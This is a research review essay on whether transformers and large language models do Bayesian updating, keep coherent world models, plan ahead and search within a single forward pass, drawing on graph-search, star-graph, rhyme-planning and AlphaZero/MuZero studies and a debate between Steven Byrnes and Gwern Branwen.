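Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested large language models against a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of its possible later predictions, weighted by how likely it considers each one. Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10, and the learner started out considering every possible bias equally likely. Its probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 0.667. That would become 9/13 after another head and 8/13 after a tail, and the weighted average of these is also 0.667. If the average were higher or lower, the learner would expect its prediction to move in that direction, and should already have adjusted it.

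Falck and colleagues found violations of this condition in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink as it should with more data, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. One can reply that training on ordinary text gives a model no reason to treat a list of numbers as tosses of one unchanging coin. Its predictions may allow for drift or repetition, since people often write such lists for a purpose. Those predictions could then follow correctly from assumptions that the experimenters don't share. But if unknown assumptions can explain any violation, the claim that language models are Bayesian rules out very little.

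Later studies differ on where the fault lies. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and colleagues found that models often start with badly biased expectations about coins but then update them roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a user whose preferences the models had to infer over several rounds. The models' predictions improved less than they should have as they received more information. After further training to imitate an ideal Bayesian's predictions, the models did much better, including on other tasks. So ordinary training had not taught the models to update properly, but their architecture allowed them to learn how.

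Departing from Bayes' rule can even be useful. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to fit linear relationships from examples in the prompt. Networks trained on a small set of relationships behaved like a Bayesian whose prior included only those relationships, and did badly on new ones. Networks trained on a sufficiently varied set began to fit new relationships too, which a strict Bayesian with the training set as its prior could not have done.

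Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues raised a different difficulty in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They traced how several language models do short sums in a single forward pass, and found that many individual neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and raised the probability of the answers that fitted. The models produced the correct answer because the neurons' combined effect raised its probability the most. The researchers found neither a procedure for carrying digits nor a simple store of memorised answers.

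Naive Bayes also adds up many weak clues, so this finding doesn't rule out something like evidence accumulation. But it counts against the idea that the network runs a generative model, because the forward model of addition is short and simple, and the models appear to have learned a large collection of discriminative shortcuts instead. Byrnes expected such a reverse model to be much harder to learn than a forward one.

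### Is there a coherent world model to reason over?

The quality of a posterior over explanations depends on the quality of the models that supply them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues presented the best-known evidence that a transformer can acquire such a model. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda then found that a simpler, linear probe worked if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

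*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network works out the board and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of it, which resembles the arithmetic result. A network can compute the board piecemeal and still represent it accurately, but such rules may fail in positions that none of them covers.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for that kind of failure in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always produced legal turns and usually found valid routes. But they often treated two routes to the same junction differently, even though the same onward journeys should be possible after either one. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them physically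 impossible. Forced detours made the networks fail much more often. Networks trained on random drives handled detours better than those trained on sensible routes, presumably because their training data included more of the unusual situations that detours create.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on simulated orbits based its predictions on Newton's law of gravity. The transformer predicted the paths of planets well. But when they trained it a little further to output the forces on the planets, the forces didn't follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The transformer seemed to have learned ways of continuing orbits without learning the compact generative model that explains them all.

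Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) report a more favourable result in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*. STRIPS is a standard way of describing planning problems by giving each action preconditions and effects. For example, a robot can stack block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on B. The researchers trained transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible, in five domains that included stacking blocks and sliding-tile puzzles. They also added test actions to check whether a network could identify which facts were true at the end of a sequence.

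Standard transformers judged every action correctly in at least 99.4% of the training sequences. They did so in only 24–58% of the test sequences, which were up to four times as long (twice as long in a maze domain). A sequence counts as wrong if even one judgement is wrong, so the error rate per action may have been low.

The researchers then used the test actions to read off the state after every step and worked out the rules from the changes. Short sequences gave nearly perfect rules. A conventional planning program, rather than the transformer, then used these rules to search for plans, and it solved 98–100% of new problems. With rules from long sequences, it solved 0–32%. So the transformers had learned enough to recover a correct model of each domain, but they stopped tracking the state properly when sequences became too long.

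### Breakdown outside the training data

The taxi routes and long action sequences bear out Byrnes's third predicted deficiency, that the imitation would break down on unfamiliar inputs. So do the hidden Markov models of Agarwal and colleagues, who trained on 20 symbols and tested on more. The figures are average errors in bits:

| Network | 20 symbols | 30 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
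| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.029 |
| Transformer without attention in its top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.79 |

The full transformer's error grew almost 400-fold but stayed small. The other model closely matched the posterior at the trained length, but by 50 symbols its error was most of 2.32 bits, the difference between certainty and a blind guess among five symbols. A network can therefore match the posterior closely on familiar data without having learned a method that works on longer sequences.

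A purpose-built system would also have some of these failures. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues changed the process that generated their sequences, the exact algorithm with the old assumptions lost as much accuracy as the transformers did. Only a loss beyond the algorithm's own can count as a failure to imitate it. They also found some failure of this kind, because the transformers' probabilities were more scattered around the exact ones on sequences of symbols chosen uniformly at random.

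The breakdown also doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of using one kind of computation to imitate another. In planning problems, whether a fact is true depends on the last action that affected it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues replaced the usual attention with a version that favours the most recent relevant item, and removed the position information. The share of long sequences judged entirely correctly rose to between 96% and nearly 100%. They also built a transformer whose parameters correspond directly to preconditions and effects. It was harder to train and needed more data than the general-purpose one, which is the opposite of what Byrnes's argument about purpose-built systems would suggest. However, gradient descent had to find the parameters in both cases.

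Standard transformers thus have the third deficiency, but its size depends on how well the architecture suits the task and how varied the training data is. Large language models are trained on far more varied data than any network in these experiments, so they should encounter fewer inputs unlike anything they were trained on. That variety also makes such inputs harder to identify, because researchers seldom know everything a large language model was trained on.

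### From small networks to large ones

The networks with the clearest Bayesian mechanisms had between about 4,000 and 3 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. More importantly, they were trained on only one type of problem with a few hidden states, so learning the correct update was the most direct way to reach a low loss. A language model has to predict every kind of text, and many simple heuristics may lower its loss more than one general method would. Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly to large models, and Agarwal and colleagues also describe transfer to large models as an open question.

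The latter group looked for similar structure in larger models in a companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025). In several families of language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, they found a direction in the last layer's activations that tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. But removing this direction from a model with 410 million parameters did not impair its Bayesian-like behaviour in the specific way one would expect if the computation depended on the direction. The direction may reflect the model's uncertainty without helping to produce it.

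## How far a language model can plan in one forward pass

The second deficiency Byrnes predicted was that a transformer's fixed number of layers would limit the quality of its search. A theorem proves that there is a limit, but it is much higher than the number of layers suggests. In experiments, trained networks usually fall well short of it because training fails to find the strategies that would bring them closer.

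### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Some jobs go faster with more workers. A thousand clerks can count the votes in an election by taking one box each, and a few colleagues can then add up the subtotals. But extra workers hardly help when each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, to find out what a computer program will print after a million steps, someone generally has to work through the steps in order.

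A transformer processes all the positions in a text at once, but only a fixed number of layers can build on one another. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that if the precision of such a network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of components that grows no faster than some power of that length. Each component does something simple, such as checking whether more than half of its inputs are on.

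Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to how much of a transformer's work happens in parallel, which is also what lets developers train transformers at enormous scale. They expect any architecture that scales as well to have similar limits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to transformers that compute with numbers far more precise than any practical system would use, so adding precision would not remove the limit.

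A fixed depth probably rules out search. One example is deciding whether a driver can get from one junction to another through one-way streets. Most complexity theorists expect this problem to lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. The theorem also describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so if the theorists are right, a 96-layer network must fail once the street map is large enough. But the theorem doesn't give that size, and the map might have to be larger than any prompt.

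Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system which takes the same time over every token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) cite this argument in *What's the plan?* and reply that a model might still do a simpler, heuristic kind of planning, as people do when they speak. A fixed amount of time may also allow more than the argument suggests, since a parallel machine can search a long way in a few steps.

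### Doubling the reach with each layer

Researchers usually study search with graphs, which are points (vertices) linked by arrows. The network receives a list of arrows in random order, a start and a goal, and has to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar et al., 2024) shows that simple proofs have the same form. Suppose that Alice is a mammal, that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, that anything with fur sheds, and that anything warm-blooded can shiver. A proof that Alice can shiver has to start from her being warm-blooded rather than from her having fur, and choosing correctly between the two requires looking a step further.

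Suppose the goal is eight arrows from the start, along a path from A through B, C and so on to I. If each layer moved one arrow further along, the network would need about eight layers. Attention can do it in fewer, because every position can look things up at the same time. At first, the position for each vertex stores only the next stop, so A stores B and C stores D. In the next layer, each position copies what its next stop stores, so A gets C and C gets E. One layer later, A gets E from C, and one layer after that it gets I from E. The reach doubles with each of these three layers, from one arrow to two, four and then eight. If several arrows lead out of a vertex, its position stores a set of vertices.

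Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a network of this kind. It walks through a graph one vertex at a time, and before each move it checks whether any unvisited neighbour is close enough to the goal. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, the check covers paths with up to this many arrows, including the one to the neighbour:

horizon = 1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

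The first layer records which two vertices each arrow joins, the second collects the neighbours of each vertex, and the last chooses the move. Each of the *k* − 3 layers in between doubles the distance that the records cover. If those layers extended the records by one arrow each, the horizon would be only *k* − 1:

| Layers | Horizon when layers double the distance | Horizon when layers add one arrow |
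|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 + 2² = 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 + 2³ = 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 + 2⁴ = 17 | 6 |

With 20 layers, the two horizons would be 131,073 and 19.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them in the deeper networks. In their construction, unlike in a GPT-style model, every position can attend to every other. The check returns only a yes or a no and doesn't pick out the shortest path. If the goal is beyond the horizon, the network has to wander until it gets closer. Each vector needs room for one number per vertex, so a large graph needs a wide network even when a few layers would be deep enough.

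Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient descent can train a two-layer network that does not look ahead to do depth-first search, if the first layer and some of the second are fixed in advance and the training examples are carefully chosen. The network follows arrows from vertex to vertex until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to the last vertex with an untried arrow. One part of the second layer scores unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to going back, so the network goes back only when no unvisited neighbours remain. A single layer could do this only if its size grew with the square of the number of vertices. But the two-layer network writes down each vertex it visits, so its search takes many forward passes.

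### A small transformer that learned to search

Saparov and colleagues showed that training can produce the doubling method. They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices each, and found that success depended on the mix of examples. Randomly generated graphs seldom require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. A network trained on a balanced mix, in which every look-ahead distance was equally common and shortcuts didn't work, was almost always right at distances of up to 20. Six layers that each advanced one arrow could not have covered 20 arrows, even by working from both ends.

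To find out how the network did it, Saparov and colleagues altered its attention weights one at a time and saw which ones affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information those weights were moving. The results fitted the doubling method, in which each vertex's position stores a set of vertices it can reach and each layer merges these sets. The network did this for every vertex at once, including those irrelevant to the question.

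This is strong evidence that a transformer can search in a single pass. These networks explore alternatives, rule out dead ends and find the route in cases they have not seen before. However, positions in these networks could attend in both directions, and a network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Larger graphs were also harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not give future transformers a robust ability to search at any size.

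### The depth ceiling

In the balanced mix, easy examples prepare the network for hard ones. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested what networks learn without that preparation. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model is given the tip of one branch as its goal and has to name the first vertex on that branch. Vertex labels are random and the links come in shuffled order, so nothing near the centre distinguishes the right branch from the others, and the model has to trace the whole branch to do better than guessing.

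Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, which is the number of links between the centre and the goal. This makes the training signal all-or-nothing. Suppose the goal is five links away and the network learns to trace three links back from it. It reaches a vertex in the middle of the right branch, which does not reveal the correct first vertex. Its guesses are no better than before, so gradient descent does not reinforce what the network has learned.

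For each model, Xu and colleagues started at depth 3 and went one deeper each time the model succeeded. They left out depth 2, where the answer is simply the goal's neighbour. To pass, a model had to beat guessing for at least one number of branches, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. It did not have to be reliable. These are the greatest depths at which each model passed:

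| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | from examples in the prompt | 7 |

The researchers could not fine-tune (further train) GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, on star graphs, so its limit might be higher with that training. They switched off its written reasoning, so it had to answer immediately.

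The failures were usually abrupt. Fine-tuned GPT-4o was almost perfect on five-link graphs with 2, 3, 5 or 10 branches, but it was no better than guessing with 4, and it failed completely at six links. Qwen 3-32B solved five-link graphs with 4 or 5 branches but not with 2, 3 or 10. Whether a training run found the method seems to have depended more on luck than on the model's capacity, because if capacity were the limit, the graphs with the fewest branches should have been the easiest.

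The course of training supports this. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is right half the time with two branches and a fifth of the time with five. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise its training graphs. It failed to complete the first stage only with ten branches. The fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages and failed only in the second.

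Xu and colleagues increased the small transformer's depth from 8 layers to 16 and 32, but it still failed at four links. Eight layers should be enough for four links even if the model follows only one link per layer. Qwen 3-32B has 64 layers and got no further than five links. So the limit in these experiments is not the one Byrnes described, although it has much the same effect.

### Carrying out a strategy and discovering it

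Earlier studies of the same kind of task had seemed to contradict each other. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reported that transformers trained on star graphs failed completely. They attributed this to training the network to predict a whole path while supplying the correct earlier vertices at each step. Only the first vertex on the right branch requires the network to look ahead. Once it has that vertex, it can predict the rest by following one link at a time, so it gets nearly every vertex right without learning to plan. Saparov and colleagues, however, trained networks that looked 20 steps ahead almost perfectly.

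Xu and colleagues reconcile these results by separating a network's ability to carry out a strategy from its ability to discover it. A network that has learned to look two steps ahead needs only one more round of the same calculation to look three steps ahead, so training on graphs of mixed depths lets it learn the strategy gradually. If it trains only on deep graphs, it has to discover the whole strategy at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan's conclusion that networks fail completely was also slightly too pessimistic, since they had not examined graphs shallow enough for a network to discover the strategy by itself.

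The best evidence for the distinction comes from testing models on deeper graphs than they were trained on. Language models trained on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models trained on graphs of depth five could solve some graphs at those greater depths. The models that failed must therefore have had enough layers and width to solve them, but lacked a training signal that led them to a solution.

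Execution is also limited. When the fine-tuned models failed on deeper graphs, many of their wrong answers were vertices on the correct branch (95% of errors for Qwen 2.5-7B). The model had apparently traced back from the goal and run out of steps before it reached the centre. This failure is much closer to what Byrnes predicted. Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write out the steps, then gradually removed them. It could then solve six-link graphs with two branches in a single pass, twice the depth it had reached without this training, but the method did not carry over fully to more complex graphs.

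It is less clear how much the exact numbers matter. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples and Qwen 3-32B had 2,000, compared with hundreds of millions in the work of Saparov and colleagues. Xu and colleagues think more data alone is unlikely to remove the ceiling, because the drop from perfect to random performance is so sudden, but they can't rule it out. Real problems also tend to offer partial clues, which star graphs are designed to remove. For example, a mathematician who has taken three correct steps of a five-step proof can often tell she is making progress.

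Star graphs also require less searching than they seem to, because a model can avoid choosing among the branches at the centre by starting from the goal, where there is only one way back. Xu and colleagues found that the small transformer's attention concentrated on the right branch when it succeeded, which suggests that it worked backwards. A network that does this follows a chain of lookups and never has to compare routes. The ceiling therefore mostly measures how many dependent steps a model can learn to take in one pass. The graphs of Saparov and colleagues test search better because they can branch in both directions.

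### What counts as latent planning

Ordinary writing seldom requires a language model to solve graph problems, but planning helps with some kinds of writing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

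The researchers trained a second network to re-express the model's activations as many features, each of which tends to stand for one concept. At the end of the first line, before the model had started the second, they found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model often ended the line with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the subject, the model wrote a line ending in "green". These changes also affected the words leading up to the rhyme.

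Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if its activations contain a representation of some later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later on.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

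The second condition excludes cases that nobody would call planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the word in between, "is", would come next whatever the capital was. The definition also requires a causal test, because a probe can predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model needs no plan to produce them.

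### Small plans in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model must settle on the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". All the models did well when the correct article was "a", partly because it is the more common word. The two smallest models always chose "a", the mid-sized ones sometimes got "an" right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got it right more than 80% of the time.

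The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had the answer. In a similar task, they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", and changed their strength. Setting these features to zero made models that had correctly chosen "an" less likely to do so. Multiplying them by five often corrected models that had chosen wrongly, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The changes had much less effect when they held all other features fixed, so part of the influence on "an" is indirect and passes through other features, such as ones that prepare the model to say "an". These results meet both conditions, although the plan extends only two words ahead.

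Couplets require a longer plan, and the results for them were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that mark the approaching line break directed its attention back to the end of the first line, from which it copied the sound to match. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it more likely, since the model was just as likely to produce it at the end of the original line as at the end of the line written with the new features in place.

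A few couplets contained something closer to a plan. The larger models sometimes activated a feature for a particular word, such as "night", before writing the phrase "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like this one in a model continuing a children's story, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". These cases were more common in larger models but still rare. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing their training loss. Like Bachmann and Nagarajan, they suspect that training gives little incentive to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct article before it has to predict "accountant".

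### Where a model keeps a rhyme

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, reporting that all 23 open models they tested, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, planned rhymes. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme and over many with another, then added the difference between the averages at a single position near the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering changed the rhyme and some of the words before it.

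They also tested whether the wording of the second line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than by chance. Subject matter could account for some of this, since a line about birds is likely to end in "sing" whether or not the writer needs a rhyme for "wing".

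The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line favours the rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written for a new rhyme suits it better than the original line does. A slight tendency to favour the rhyme could show up in the first test but not in the second.

Where researchers intervene also matters. Steering at the last word of the first line may change the sound the model reads there when it later needs a rhyme. The rhyme would then change even if the model had made no plan, as it would if someone had edited the first line. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning. The break has no sound of its own, so if the model uses information about the rhyme from that position, it must have already worked out that information or copied it there.

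In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared two positions, the last word of a couplet's first line and the line break after it, in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They ran the model on both lines, copied its activations at one position from the "dread" run into the "doom" run, and counted how often the next line rhymed with "dread". Copying activations at the last word worked in most models, with peak rates of 74% in Qwen3-32B and 86% in Llama-3.1-70B. Copying them at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time.

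In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads (each layer runs several of these attention operations in parallel). In every other model they tested, the influence apparently stayed at the last word. A probe could still decode the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, but two of those models didn't use that information there. The causal results come from only five pairs of lines, so the rates are rough, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain.

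The behaviour that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not seem to occur in every large model. Llama-3.1-70B showed no sign of it, although it has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, which did, so size alone can't explain the difference. Ma and Rui don't know what makes Gemma-3-27B different.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Good planners also keep alternatives in mind. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in small GPT-style models they had trained. They compressed each model's activations into short codes, then measured the mutual information between the codes from before the model began to answer and those from each later token. Mutual information is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another.

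How far ahead the model appeared to plan depended on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, where most rules are local, the early activations carried the most information about the next token and about a fifth as much about the tenth token after that. When the model had to find a path through a graph, the early activations also carried a lot of information about later vertices. On short paths, they carried more about the second vertex along the way than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

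To test whether the model plans alternatives, the researchers used graphs that each contained two correct paths and one useless path, with no shared vertices. They looked at cases in which the model had found one of the correct paths. On four-vertex paths, the early activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the useless one. On six-vertex paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model found a correct path 60% of the time, compared with 92% on the shorter ones. The model had apparently computed something about both correct paths before it output one.

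Mutual information can't show whether the model compared the two paths before choosing. But the result is what one would expect from the method Saparov and colleagues found, which computes which vertices each vertex can reach and so marks both routes as leading to the goal.

### Whether holding a planned word amounts to search

A planned word is a goal, and search is only one way to choose or reach a goal. In the carrot couplet, the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with "grab it" and relates to carrots. A network could score every word for sound and for subject, add the two scores and pick the word with the highest total. As with the purple jar, neither score depends on the other, so this takes no search. The presence of "habit" alongside "rabbit" fits Byrnes's picture of contradictory models competing until one wins, but it also fits any system that ranks words. Such a system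 always has a second-ranked word, which will usually replace the first when someone suppresses it.

Writing a line that leads naturally to "rabbit" is a better candidate for search, because the words before the rhyme have to make sense together and end in the right place. To show that a model searches for such a line, an experiment would have to find it evaluating several possible lines and rejecting those that don't reach the rhyme. None of these studies found that. The model may instead have learned to use a comparison when a line has to end with an animal. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning for "an accountant" and planning for a rhyme use different mechanisms, which suggests separate methods more than a general procedure for reaching goals.

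The graph networks do search, by any ordinary definition, and chess networks also show some look-ahead within a single pass. But the graph networks search only among a few dozen vertices listed in the prompt. Doubling works because routes are simple to combine. If A leads to C and C leads to E, then A leads to E, regardless of the vertices in between. Message passing along a string of letters depends on a similar property.

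In some explanations of the world, how well each part fits depends on all the others, so a network can't build the answer from separate records of the parts. It would need a record for each combination, and even a handful of parts can have far more combinations than the activations of any existing model could hold. Otherwise, in a single pass it can only produce a good guess or evaluate a small selection of combinations. Writing out intermediate steps allows more rounds of calculation, but the model still has to select which combinations to try.

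## Whether training can replace search in games

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes guessed that a network that had to discover Monte Carlo tree search during training might run it a million times less efficiently than AlphaZero's hand-written code. A commenter objected that enough training can make the search unnecessary. Board games are a good test of this because the same network can play with or without search.

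### How AlphaZero searches

In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, which applied the same approach to chess and shogi as well as Go. For any board position, AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the position's value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

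The search builds a tree in which each branch is a move. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list the three numbers that the program stores for each branch: the prior probability *P* that the network gave the move, the number of visits *N*, and the action value *Q*, which is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that branch. One simulation has four steps:

1. Select: starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
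2. Expand: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluate: the network estimates the value of the new position and the probabilities of the moves available there.
4. Back up: the program returns along the path, adds one visit to every branch on it and updates each average. It flips the sign of the value at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The score in the first step is

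score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + *N*)

where the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network likes and that the search has neglected.

Suppose there are two legal moves and *c* is 1. The network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average value of 0.1, while B has 20 visits and an average value of 0.3. A then scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 10/81, or 0.20, and B scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 10/21, or 0.40, so the next simulation explores B. If the averages stay the same, A will have about 155 visits after 1,600 simulations and B about 1,445. The program chooses its move according to the visit counts, so it will probably play B, even though the network gave B a probability of only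 0.2.

The visits also train the network. Their proportions, here 0.10 and 0.90, become the target π for the network's move probabilities *p*, and the result of the game *z* becomes the target for its value estimate *v*. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, gradient descent minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(move) × log *p*(move)

After this training, the network favours B before any search, and the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and generated 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, using 1,600 simulations for each move. It then beat the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion by 100 games to 0, according to Google DeepMind (2017). This kind of training is a form of amortised inference, and Byrnes compared it to the way he thinks the brain caches the results of running its generative models.

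AlphaZero relies on a perfect simulator of the rules to work out the result of each move, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model of the game instead. This model predicts only what the search needs: the reward, the value and the likely moves. It doesn't reproduce the board or the screen. DeepMind's engineers still wrote the search algorithm.

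### The objection to Byrnes's example

The objection in the comments began with MuZero. It apparently came from Gwern Branwen, since Byrnes's later correction to the essay thanks "gwern". When another commenter replied that MuZero has a tree search built in, Branwen answered that MuZero's search is not really Monte Carlo search, which plays random games through to the end. Byrnes was willing to call it just "tree search". Branwen's other arguments matter more because they don't depend on what the search is called.

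Branwen argued that a network can do the search itself, and gave the example of TreeQN, a 2018 design. TreeQN uses a learned model to predict the result of each action, then of each action that could follow, and so on to a fixed depth. It passes the values back up the tree, and gradient descent trains the whole calculation. It runs on ordinary hardware without anything like a millionfold slowdown. But Byrnes pointed out that people had deliberately put the tree into the code. TreeQN therefore shows that neural operations can express a tree search efficiently, but leaves open whether a generic network would discover one. It also explores every action, which is practical only in small trees. With four actions and a depth of three, there are 84 positions to evaluate, whereas Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, which gives more than 15 million sequences of three moves.

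Branwen also argued that a network can learn to do without tree search. Researchers can train it to give the answers that a search would have found, which is called distillation, or make it larger and train it for longer. Branwen thought the network did "almost all of the work" and the search only corrected occasional blind spots. Branwen was ready to bet that a larger MuZero without search could match the original with search, given 10 to 1,000 times as much computation.

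The other commenter called these "dubious interpretations". This commenter said that AlphaGo Zero's network was not very strong without search, and that the MuZero paper didn't test MuZero on chess or Go without search, so nobody could tell from the paper how strong its network alone would be.

Byrnes conceded part of the argument. If the basic toolkit of neural networks includes any operation that would look normal in today's code, such as looking up entries in a tree, then it covers many more algorithms than he had assumed. He therefore narrowed his claim from neural networks in general to particular architectures. He also set out six views of how far AGI will have to depart from present networks:

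1. Scaling up any deep network, with suitable data and training goals but no other changes, will produce AGI, and this is how people will in fact build it.
2. That would work in principle, but AGI will in practice include some tweaks, because people keep finding more efficient designs.
3. The tweaks are necessary.
4. The necessary changes are substantive additions to the computation.
5. The additions include key steps that are not matrix multiplications or the other standard operations of neural networks.
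6. AGI will not contain anything like a deep network, even as one component.

Byrnes put Branwen at view 2, but Branwen claimed to be closer to view 3. Branwen thought the world already had enough hardware for one training run at human scale, but that researchers design networks by trial and error and so need methods efficient enough to allow many runs. Byrnes gave almost no weight to view 6 and divided his belief among views 2 to 5, though TreeQN made him wonder whether to move some of it from 5 to 4. That shift would weaken his main argument only slightly, because even if view 3 is right, scaling up an unmodified transformer won't produce AGI.

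### Where the factor of a million comes from

Nobody has measured the millionfold penalty, and Byrnes's guess assumed that the network would have to emulate a serial computer. But a network can get an algorithm's results without reproducing its steps. The small transformers that learned to search graphs, for instance, worked on every vertex at once instead of emulating a serial computer.

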